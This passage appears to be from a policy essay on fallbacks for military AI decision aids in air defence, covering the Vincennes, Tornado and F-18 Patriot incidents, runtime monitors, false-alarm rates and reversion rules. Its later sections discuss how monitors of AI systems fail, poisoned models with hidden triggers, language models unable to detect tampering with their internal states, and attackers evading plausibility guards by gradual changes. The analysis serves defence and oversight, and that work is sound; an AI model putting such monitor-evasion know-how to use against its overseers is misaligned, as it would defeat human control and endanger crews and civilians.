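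Unlike copies of the same software, people also differ in how they respond to the same information. Given the same false landing guidance, four of the 30 pilots carried on regardless, and the others used five different ways to land. Smith and colleagues see such variety as a concern, because aviation depends on well-defined procedures, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to predict what a crew will do. Similarly, people on the *Sides*, a second ship with a different radar and no gun battle of its own, read the same aircraft differently. Smith and colleagues also report that all 30 pilots got through the attacks safely, and they credit the pilots' existing training.

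Better displays could help with some of the failures on the *Vincennes*. The ship's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so the captain depended on what people told him. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show it there and asked the Navy to look into making the transponder reader follow the selected track. Crowe wanted a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and wanted vital data kept separate from the rest. These changes would help a crew read a working system, but if attackers took over the aid, showing altitude on the large screens would only make a false altitude easier to read, unless the figure came from the radar without passing through the aid.

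The aid's explanations are a weak safeguard, since an intruder might control them too. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the designs that best counter automation bias get people to question an aid's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A display might therefore show a track's raw radar height and transponder code beside the aid's label, and require the operator to confirm one of them before firing. This check would take a few seconds, so it suits an engagement lasting minutes better than one lasting 20 seconds.

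Practice could make the check faster. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought simulator training for cyber attacks would be valuable, though they said so to the person running the experiment and may have been polite. Smith and colleagues cite research that offers better support, suggesting that unpredictable training helps pilots cope with surprises and that warnings help them keep monitoring during an attack. But military exercises limit simulated attacks, so crews may seldom experience a convincing one.

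Some of the pilots warned that such training could teach people to ignore or distrust their systems. A crew that meets a compromised aid in every exercise will learn that its recommendations are usually false. Exercises should instead teach crews how to check whether a recommendation is right. Some should therefore include strange but correct recommendations, and instructors should mark a crew down for rejecting them. Fogarty proposed something similar after the *Vincennes* incident. In live missile exercises, he wanted some of the approaching drones to fly like airliners, with the proper transponder codes, close to others that imitate an attack.

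## What a safe fallback is

An officer who rejects the aid's advice needs another basis for deciding what to do about the track. Johnson, whose lists of attacks on decision aids appeared earlier, covers this under "safe fail", one of four strategies for keeping AI systems safe. The other three are safer design, safety margins such as better-checked training data, and procedures such as audits. In Johnson's scheme, a system fails safely if operators can override it and work manually, or if it detects its own uncertainty, alerts them and reverts to manual operation.

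If an intruder controls the aid, the crew can't count on it to give that alert. The scheme also assumes that the crew will be safe working manually, but that depends on what is flying towards them.

### Three ways to fail

Engineers distinguish three ways in which a system can respond to a fault:

- A fail-safe system enters a state that causes no serious harm. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them and the train stops.
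- A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault, usually because it has spare parts running alongside the main ones. Some automatic landing systems can lose a component close to the ground and still finish the landing.
- A system that degrades gracefully loses its abilities a few at a time. A radar that loses some of its transmitters may still see large aircraft but miss small drones.

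The fail-safe approach needs a safe state, a condition the system can enter on failure without causing serious harm. A train has one almost everywhere because it can stop, but an aircraft in flight has none, so its critical systems have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure.

Suppose a destroyer's decision aid fails while ten tracks are approaching, and the crew has too little time to tell missiles from airliners. If the ship is near an airline route in peacetime and all ten are airliners, firing could kill thousands, while holding fire does no harm. If it is under attack and all ten are missiles, the crew can fire without doing harm but could lose the ship by waiting. If nine are missiles and one is an airliner, the crew must either let nine missiles through or shoot down the airliner.

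Shutting down the aid stops it from recommending a wrong shot but does not make the ship safe, because the ship's safest action depends on which tracks are hostile, and the crew has just lost the means of finding out. A designer therefore cannot build in one response to failure that suits every voyage. A commander can choose a response for the situation, such as holding fire near an airline route, and change it when the situation changes. But if an enemy times the shutdown to coincide with the first salvo of a war, the ship will still be on its peacetime setting.

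### The RAF Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and British and US witnesses.

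The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a symbol on the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

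The aircraft's IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning.

The symbol was wrong because the criteria in the Patriot's computer were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado matched them. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

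The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links, but they lacked the widest available picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped, making the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It listed the battery's isolation as one of eight contributory factors.

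Isolation may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a separate factor, but their importance is less certain because a power failure that disabled the encrypted mode might have disabled Mode 1 too.

The board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply from the aircraft would have prevented the engagement, while working communications, by giving the crew the wider picture, would only have made a correct identification more likely. American findings support this caution. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises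 the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole war and found that even a battery with its equipment could be "very much alone". The links and software for sharing tracks between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not yet exist in the form that planners assumed.

Full communications might therefore have saved the Tornado, but nobody can be sure. The case shows more clearly the danger of having a cut-off unit fall back on its own sensors and its right of self-defence. The crew relied on the same software that had made the mistake, so their fallback gave them no check on it. The self-defence rule let them fire without asking anyone when they had the least information. Both countries found that the crew had followed the rules, so discipline alone would not have prevented the shot.

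### Two repairs that went wrong

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. Batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of its human side, describes this in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

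Less than two weeks later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. The officer either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure.

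The standby arrangement was safe only while the launchers stayed on standby. The battalion was in contact with its batteries this time, so communications alone do not prevent a wrong engagement.

The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. This ruled out another shot like the one at the Tornado, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval. In effect, the order took the Patriots out of the war. It did no harm because no more missiles came. Earlier in the war, Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. If the Air Force had imposed the same rule on the first day, it might have saved three airmen but let some of the nine missiles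 through.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Several modes lie between using the full aid and holding fire, and each needs firing rules that match what the crew can still tell about a track. The US Army's air-defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), has three settings for such rules. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, it may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order. The last column of the table applies these settings to the destroyer.

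| Fallback | What it needs | What it can no longer do | Suitable firing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid with some functions withdrawn | Good reason to think the remaining functions are sound | Fire by itself, or rank threats | Weapons tight, with human approval for every shot |
| Older rule-based software | Its own computer, a current threat library and trained users | Recognise unfamiliar tactics or combine many kinds of data | Weapons tight, with a second source for anything that could be an aircraft |
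| Manual control from own sensors | A working radar, current IFF codes, a radio and a practised crew | Handle many or very fast threats, or see beyond its own sensors | Weapons tight if the crew can still identify tracks, otherwise weapons hold |
| Holding fire | Another defender, or a commander who accepts the risk | Stop an attack | No firing without a specific order, even in apparent self-defence |

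Withdrawing some functions is the least disruptive step. If the crew doubts the aid's threat ranking but not its tracking, they can keep the tracks and rank the threats themselves. This works only if the designers separated the functions. Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points for an operator to influence an engagement. Current doctrine includes an "engage hold" order, which stops the system from automatically engaging one track but leaves the system in automatic mode. Withdrawing functions gives little protection if an intruder controls the aid, because the functions the crew keeps may still show false tracks.

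Older rule-based software is easier to inspect than a machine-learning model, and it has no training data to poison. But it can still be wrong, as when software of this kind mistook the Tornado for a missile even though nobody had tampered with its criteria.

The loss of performance may also be large. In a 2021 thesis that Johnson summarises, Daniel Edwards, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulated a ship using a laser against a swarm of drones. The ship won 100 of 112 simulated battles (89 per cent) when it shot at the armed drones first, and 106 of 161 (66 per cent) when it shot at the nearest drone first. Shooting at the nearest drone is a natural fallback for a ship that can no longer tell which drones are armed, because it needs only a range to each target. On these figures, however, the ship would lose about three times as often. The simulation covered one weapon against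 one kind of threat, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

The usefulness of manual control depends even more on the threat. The Patriot's semi-automatic mode leaves each shot at an aircraft to the operator, but Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for people to carry out step by step. A crew facing ballistic missiles may have no useful manual mode, and would then have to choose between using automation it distrusts and not firing.

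A fallback that stops a unit from firing has to be stricter than "weapons hold", the strictest of the three settings in today's manual, because that setting still allows fire in self-defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself, so "weapons hold" would have allowed the shot. To rule out that shot, the Air Force had to take away the right of self-defence as well. Few commanders would impose that on a unit that might really be under attack, and under the manual, self-defence is inherent in every set of rules.

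The manual allows the crew to use different settings for different kinds of aircraft and different volumes of airspace, and it recommends judging ballistic missiles by their trajectory, which no airliner can follow. A ship without its aid could therefore keep firing at targets on ballistic trajectories and hold fire on anything that flies like an aircraft. This partly solves the problem of the nine missiles and the airliner, but it fails if the missiles fly like aircraft, as cruise missiles do, or if the ballistic track is false, as it was when the F-18 was shot down.

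A crew does not have to move down the ladder of fallbacks one step at a time. Under heavy missile attack, older software in automatic mode may be safer than manual control, even though it is higher on the ladder. Near an airline route, a crew in doubt could go straight to holding fire.

### When the fallback fails too

A fallback helps only if it still works after whatever disabled the aid. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. It carried two identical navigation units, one as a backup for the other. A number grew too large for the software in both units to handle, and the backup shut down a fraction of a second before the main unit did. The backup was protection against a broken component, but it ran the same code as the main unit and so had the same error.

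An older program on a destroyer could share several things with the aid it replaces:

- Both may run on the same servers, or accept the same administrator's password.
- Both may use the same threat library, so one false entry misleads both.
- The older program may receive its tracks from the aid, in which case it applies sound rules to false data.
- Both may rely on the same link to other ships.

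Under the Army's manual, a unit should plan primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods of communication, and the alternate or contingency method should not rely on the primary. The same principle would suit fallbacks for decision aids. A navy could test a fallback in an exercise by switching off the aid, its servers and its data links and seeing what still works.

Complete separation has drawbacks. A second system needs its own updates, spares and training, and old software may contain vulnerabilities that nobody fixes any more. If the second system stays connected to the ship's network, it may give an intruder another way in. A fallback also cannot be completely independent, since a ship may have only one large radar. The sensible aim is to stop the two systems sharing the parts that an attacker could most easily reach, which are more likely to be passwords, servers and update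 channels than the radar.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a well-developed method, called the Simplex architecture, for using software they do not fully trust. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University created it in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller, which performs well but may contain errors, with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. A switch selects which one controls the system.

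Take a motorised cart that balances an upright pole. The simple controller can recover the pole from a small lean but not from a large one. Engineers work out in advance the set of positions and speeds from which it can always recover, called R here. The system then repeats a short cycle, many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, u, such as a push to the left.
2. The switch reads the present state of the cart and pole, x, and predicts the state that would follow, f(x, u).
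3. If that state is inside R, the switch passes the command to the motor.
4. If it is outside R, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the pole is steady, the complex controller may get another chance.

In short:

**use u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise use the simple controller**

If the pole starts inside R, it never leaves, because every accepted command keeps it there and so does the simple controller. This holds even if the complex controller is full of errors or under an enemy's control, provided that the sensor readings are correct, the prediction f is accurate, and nobody can tamper with the switch or the simple controller. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose flight controls pair a sophisticated set of control laws with a simpler set derived from the 747.

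The guarantee does not hold if the complex controller is a decision aid and the simple one is the crew or an older program. Nobody can calculate R for an engagement, because whether the ship is safe depends on what the approaching pilots intend as well as on speeds and positions. Neither firing nor holding fire keeps both the ship and the airliners safe from every starting point, so neither can serve as the simple controller. The switch would also have to detect whether the aid had identified a track correctly, which is about as hard as identifying the track.

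An officer who has seen a false label may still believe it after the aid is off, as the crew of the *Vincennes* kept believing an aircraft was an F-14 after one operator had announced it as one. This problem does not arise with a motor, which never receives a command that the switch rejects. People also need time to take over, while the cart changes controllers within one cycle.

The architecture is still useful for narrower jobs. A small, separate program between the aid and the launcher could block any launch at a climbing track in a civil air corridor, or limit how many interceptors the ship fires in a minute without new approval. Engineers could check such a program thoroughly, and it would keep working even if an intruder controlled the aid, provided the program had its own radar data. But like a launch key, it would not help against a hidden missile. An enemy who learned the rule could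 also send missiles along the corridor. The crew would need a way to override the block, and an intruder might try to use it.

### What official texts require

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego wrote that under the directive's procedures, weapons should work as intended, stay within geographical limits, "allow for termination" and be suitably robust to an adversary's manipulation.

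That version may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In the letter, Gallego (2026) objected that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The directive leaves out decision aids, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose in their policy memo that the Pentagon extend it. Under their proposal, a named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and operators would carefully review every such target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the Pentagon should treat the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Either change would bring decision aids under closer review but would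 not by itself give a crew anything to use once the aid was off. The memo's recommendations focus on making aids more reliable and people more accountable.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply more widely. One of the five is that AI should be "governable", which means that users must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", as quoted by Johnson. This covers decision aids as well as weapons, but it requires only that users can switch the aid off, so a navy could comply by providing a power switch and no fallback.

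Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, also covers AI in defence generally. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. That principle sets a standard for the aid itself, but even a highly reliable aid will sometimes fail, and its crew may be less ready when it does.

The older air-defence doctrine is the most specific about what to do after a loss. *FM 3-01* lets a commander take charge of the unit's weapons only once the unit has lost all voice, data and chat links to higher headquarters. This makes clear who is in charge in an emergency. But the Tornado battery still had a relay through its neighbour, so it would not have met today's condition. A unit with one poor link may be worse placed than the doctrine assumes, because it can neither get a clear picture from headquarters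 nor claim the full authority of an isolated unit.

The manual also gives the isolated commander the same rules as before, even though the commander now has worse evidence for applying them. A rule such as "fire at tracks identified as hostile" is much less reliable when the unit can no longer check an identification with anyone. A force could prepare a second set of rules for isolated units, stricter for aircraft and unchanged for ballistic missiles. Units would then miss more engagements, but only against cruise missiles and enemy aircraft.

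### Whether people can still do it by hand

Every fallback mode relies on skills that the crew may seldom use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI may erode people's ability to make complex assessments on their own, and Hawley expects operators to lose basic proficiency as they get less hands-on practice. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, though Hawley's draws on decades of watching Patriot crews. He observed that soldiers did not stay in the job long enough to become really good at it.

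Studies of other professions broadly support the concern. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

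The clearest evidence about AI comes from medicine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. In colonoscopies done without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so another change, such as a different mix of patients, may explain the drop. But the drop appeared within months, among experienced doctors.

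Neither group was an air-defence crew, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for one. Still, identifying a track is much more like spotting a growth or a failed instrument than like steering an aircraft, so that skill may fade too. Crew members who joined the ship after the aid was installed may never have learned it.

Simulator practice without the aid is a limited remedy. Hawley notes that the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are also the hardest to train for. He also criticises Army training before 2003 for rewarding rote drills over critical thinking. A crew that rehearses the same four-missile attack every month will get quicker at that attack but may learn little about identifying an unfamiliar track. To judge the fallback, a navy would have to measure how many varied threats its crews can handle without the aid. It would then have to base its plans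 on that number rather than on the aid's performance.

### Getting the aid back

The crew will want the aid back as soon as possible, and the quickest method is to restart it. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot system failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, recounts that the system's timing error had grown during long continuous operation. A restart would have cleared the error. Specialists knew about it and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a reboot.

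A restart does not remove an intruder who has altered the stored software. For that, technicians need a known clean state, a copy of the software, settings and data that they have good reason to believe nobody has tampered with. Recovery then takes several steps:

1. Disconnect the aid, and save its logs and memory so that investigators can find out what happened.
2. Work out when the intrusion began, because any backup made after that date may contain it.
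3. Rebuild the aid from an older copy stored offline, after checking the copy's digital fingerprint against a record kept elsewhere.
4. Close the way in and replace every password and key that the intruder could have seen. Otherwise the intruder can simply return.
5. Feed the aid recorded tracks whose identities are known, then run it beside the fallback without acting on its advice.
6. Return its functions one at a time, leaving any power to fire until last.

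The second step is often the hardest. After a long intrusion, which the Cloud One breach may have been, a backup from the month before the intrusion was discovered might be as compromised as the live system. An older copy is safer but lacks recent updates, including details of new enemy weapons.

A poisoned model is even harder to deal with. If the trigger was in the training data, the original copy contains it too, and its digital fingerprint will still match. The force would need a model trained on different data, or would have to work without one. If an aid learns in service, restoring the version from before the enemy's harmless drone flights would remove the false lesson, but also everything useful the aid had learned since.

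Few of these steps are possible during an engagement. A ship at sea may have no specialist on board and no link fast enough to download a replacement, so it may have to finish the battle, or the whole voyage, on its fallback. Switching back to the repaired aid needs as much care as switching to the fallback. The F-18's pilot died because an officer brought launchers back to ready without taking account of the software's mode. Before reconnecting a repaired aid to any weapon, the crew should check which mode it is in, which tracks it still holds and what it will do as soon as a launcher becomes available.

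## When to stop relying on the aid

A crew with a good fallback still has to decide when to switch to it. If they wait too long, a compromised aid (one that an enemy has taken over or corrupted) keeps influencing whether they fire. If they switch too soon, they give up a working aid, perhaps in the middle of an attack. They need evidence about whether the aid is compromised, and a rule for how much evidence justifies switching.

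### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the software | Altered code or settings | False data, or a trigger planted before anyone took the fingerprint |
| Comparison with an independent sensor | A false, missing or mislabelled track | Anything that misleads both sources |
| Test inputs with known answers | A general loss of accuracy | A trigger that the tests do not contain |
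| Monitor for unusual inputs or uncertain outputs | Conditions unlike the training data | Confident mistakes on ordinary-looking data |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A separate computer has to compute the code, because an intruder who controls the aid could make it display the expected one. Even a genuine match shows only that nobody has altered the software. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives the example of a mobile phone that truthfully reports bad reception its owner caused on purpose. Every security check passes, but the network still adjusts to conditions an attacker chose.

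Civil aviation has the most experience of comparing instruments under attack, because false satellite navigation signals are now common. EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists warning signs for pilots, such as disagreement between navigation positions or an abnormal gap between ground speed and airspeed. But the comparison has to come before the computer merges the data. According to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, some aircraft give satellite data priority over other sources. Their computers may then adopt a false position even though the inertial instruments still have the right one. A decision aid that merges several sensors into one track could hide a disagreement in the same way.

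Test inputs work best against common errors. If a fault makes the aid misidentify one track in 100, 100 recorded tracks have a 63 per cent chance of exposing it, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. These figures do not apply if an intruder can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Test tracks therefore need to look like real ones, but they must never reach a launcher in automatic mode.

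### How well monitors work

Automatic monitors can check every input while the crew does something else. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on software that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's approach. One monitor checked that the aircraft was on the kind of approach the software was built for. Another looked for images with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third looked for unusual activity inside the model.

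On 2,212 computer-generated images, the software made errors in about 20 per cent. The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected many correct results. Per 1,000 images, the figures were:

| | Monitors rejected | Monitors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Software was wrong | 97 | 105 |
| Software was right | 311 | 487 |

Only 24 per cent of the rejections caught real errors. Among the accepted images, the error rate was still 18 per cent, hardly better than with no monitor. A pilot would have lost two-fifths of the software's output, and Dario and colleagues consider that loss too great for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their method and set a strict standard for a correct result, so other monitors may well do better.

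They also degraded the images with blur, fog and electronic noise. At medium noise, the monitor for unusual images rejected every image, including the 40 per cent that the software got right. The monitor inside the model caught only about 6 per cent of the errors. None of these tests was a deliberate attack, in which an enemy would try to make the false input look ordinary.

Other recent work gives reasons to be cautious about good test results. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the improvement from a new detector appeared about ten times larger in a pilot test than in the main evaluation. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, points out that even if a monitor ranks failures well, its false alarms, misses and usable warning time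 must also be measured. On a ship, a warning five seconds before the last chance to fire comes too late if the crew needs 30 seconds to decide without the aid.

### An aid that monitors itself

As part of Johnson's "safe fail" strategy, the aid monitors itself and hands control back when it detects its own uncertainty. Johnson calls this self-monitoring metacognition, a psychology term for thinking about one's own thinking, and lists 14 capabilities the aid might need, such as detecting unfamiliar situations, predicting poor performance and recording past failures.

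This could help with ordinary faults. An aid that encountered a new type of drone might report low confidence instead of classifying it as a familiar type. But there is little evidence yet from military tasks. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025) describes the technology as emerging. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) report only baseline results from a simulated task, to which they have not yet added the AI aid they plan to study.

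After a takeover, the intruder could suppress the aid's warnings about itself and make it show high confidence throughout. The aid may also fail to detect the tampering in the first place. Researchers have tested this on language models, which are very different from radar software but are the systems with the most evidence:

- Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word while 19 models were writing their answers. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the affected replies stated that someone had swapped a word. Some models blamed a typing error or a joke of their own.
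- Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that four models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from an unusual prompt.
- Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect such tampering. The best one detected 95.5 per cent of cases with no false alarms. But a trained model detected almost none when the change was of a sufficiently different kind, and the trained models were easier to manipulate than the originals.

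The last result is the most damaging for self-monitoring because it shows that a model can correctly report an attack and still give the attacker's answer. A report is still useful if it reaches a crew who can act on it. Cetoli's experiment also suggests that monitors outside the model might detect the word swaps, which left a measurable trace in all 19 models' internal probabilities even when the text did not mention them. Nobody has yet shown that an alarm based on this trace would have an acceptable false-alarm rate.

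An outside monitor needs its own evidence. Al-Eryani proves, for a mathematical model of a mobile network, that a monitor that reads only an AI agent's messages cannot tolerate any attacker. The same basic difficulty arises with two radars. If they disagree and an enemy may have corrupted one, the crew can tell that something is wrong but not which radar to believe. With a third radar, the crew can follow the two that agree.

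Readings that the enemy cannot influence are worth even more. In Al-Eryani's simulated network, the monitor took six readings from phones, which an attacker might control, and a few from counters inside the base stations. It could tolerate one corrupted phone reading with two trusted counters, and all six with three. These numbers assume perfect measurements and a fallback known to be safe, so they do not carry over to a warship, but they suggest that a navy should first protect a few well-chosen sensors instead of adding many vulnerable ones.

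### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer networks.

Suppose that an enemy compromises the aid in 1 in 1,000 missions. A monitor catches 90 per cent of these attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound missions. In 100,000 missions, the results would be:

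| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Aid sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8 per cent. Catching every attack would raise this only to 9 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. Axelsson therefore concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. The Pentagon's guidance on cyber testing, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, covers whether a system can detect, report and recover from the effects of an attack, but its list of these abilities sets no limit on false alarms.

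The base rate also changes with place and time. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) quotes long-haul airlines as saying that almost all their flights from Europe to Asia-Pacific and the Middle East encounter satellite interference. A pilot who sees a navigation warning on those routes has good reason to suspect interference, but the same warning over an ocean where interference is rare is more likely to be a fault.

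### The reversion rule

A probability of 8 per cent does not settle what the crew should do, because one mistake may be much worse than the other. Let q be the probability that the aid is compromised. Let C be the extra loss from using a compromised aid instead of the fallback, and G the extra loss from using the fallback instead of a sound aid. Then:

**revert when q × C > (1 − q) × G**

After the alarm in the example, C must be about eleven times G to justify reversion. The rule can also give the probability at which the crew should revert:

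**revert when q > G / (C + G)**

In the earlier example of twelve missiles, a crew with a sound aid misses none and a crew without it misses eight, so G is 8. A compromised aid can at worst make the crew miss all twelve, four more than with no aid, so C is 4. The table adds two variations and gives losses in missed missiles.

| Situation | C | G | Revert when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve missiles over empty sea | 4 | 8 | 67% |
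| The same, but a compromised aid would also make the ship hit an airliner, counted as 100 missed missiles | 104 | 8 | 7% |
| Four missiles, which the crew can handle by hand | 4 | 0 | 0% |

If an alarm puts q at 8 per cent, the crew should keep using the aid in the first case and stop using it in the second. In the third case, any suspicion is enough reason to stop, because the crew doesn't need the aid.

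The large attack may itself be evidence that the aid is compromised, because an enemy who has secretly gained control of it will probably wait to use it until it matters. If the aid is compromised in 1 in 20 missions that involve a large salvo, the same alarm raises q to 83 per cent, and the crew should revert even over empty sea. Nobody has good data on these rates for real weapons, so a precise q would be misleading. The rule is still useful because the crew only needs to judge whether q is above or below the threshold. Commanders can work out thresholds for common situations in advance, since crews won't do the calculations while missiles are approaching.

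### When the enemy sets off the alarm

If the crew stops using the aid at every alarm, anyone who can set off the alarm can shut the aid down without breaking into it. An enemy might fly an oddly shaped decoy or transmit strange radar signals until the monitor for unusual inputs raises an alarm. The monitor would be working correctly, because the inputs are unusual.

*ConfGuard* (2026) tests a related attack on an AI agent that schedules maintenance. Attackers altered sensor data so that healthy engines appeared to be failing. A guard that checked whether the changes were physically plausible cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 14 per cent. An idealised attacker who changed the readings in small, plausible steps still succeeded in 64 per cent of cases. A real attacker would have less control over the readings, but the result shows that gradual changes can get past a check for sudden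 ones.

Deliberate false alarms also make real ones less credible. If an enemy sets off the alarm in another 999 sound missions in the example, the share of alarms that are real drops from 8 to 4 per cent. The crew may learn to ignore the alarm, which would help an enemy planning a takeover. IFALPA warns that a pilot who has received a false terrain warning may be tempted to disregard a real one later. A commercial pilot quoted by the Californian broadcaster KEYT said crews sometimes have to silence the terrain alarms.

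A navy can reduce this problem by giving less weight to alarms that an outsider could easily cause. An outsider can create strange radar signals without access to the ship, whereas an altered software fingerprint means that the files have changed, though the cause could be an update that a technician forgot to record. Either kind of alarm could trigger a further check instead of switching the aid off by itself.

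### Confirmation and partial reversion

Suppose the crew has a second, independent check with the same error rates as the first. If both give an alarm, the probability that the aid is compromised rises from 8 to 89 per cent. But if the crew requires both alarms before acting, it will catch only 81 per cent of attacks instead of 90. The improvement disappears if one cause, such as a storm or an enemy decoy, sets off both.

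Waiting for confirmation takes time. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats the rule for handing over control as a policy to optimise, trading off delay against false alarms. It also addresses what information the person taking over should receive. A crew that reverts to manual control in the middle of an engagement needs to know which tracks it has already fired at, preferably from a record kept outside the aid.

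While it waits, the crew can take the less drastic step of requiring human approval for every shot. Suppose that this would lead to one missed missile, and that a compromised aid in automatic mode would hit an airliner, again counted as 100 missed missiles. The threshold for this step is then 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so a single alarm is enough to justify it while the crew keeps using the rest of the aid.

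Pilots can also turn off part of an aid and keep the rest. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews, where their procedures allow it, to turn off only the look-ahead mode of the ground-proximity system to prevent false alerts at cruising altitude. This is sensible high above the ground, but near an airport it would remove a warning that pilots may need. RNT Foundation reports that a quarter of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025 happened during approach. Whether to turn off part of an aid therefore depends on whether the crew can do without that function at that moment.

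### Going back to the aid

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a design in which a trusted system takes over when the AI fails, and the monitor restores the AI's control once it recovers. This works for a temporary fault, but for a weapons crew under attack, an automatic return could be worse than losing the aid completely, because an enemy could repeatedly set off the alarm and let it clear. In the earlier missile example, a crew that restarted at every change handled no missiles.

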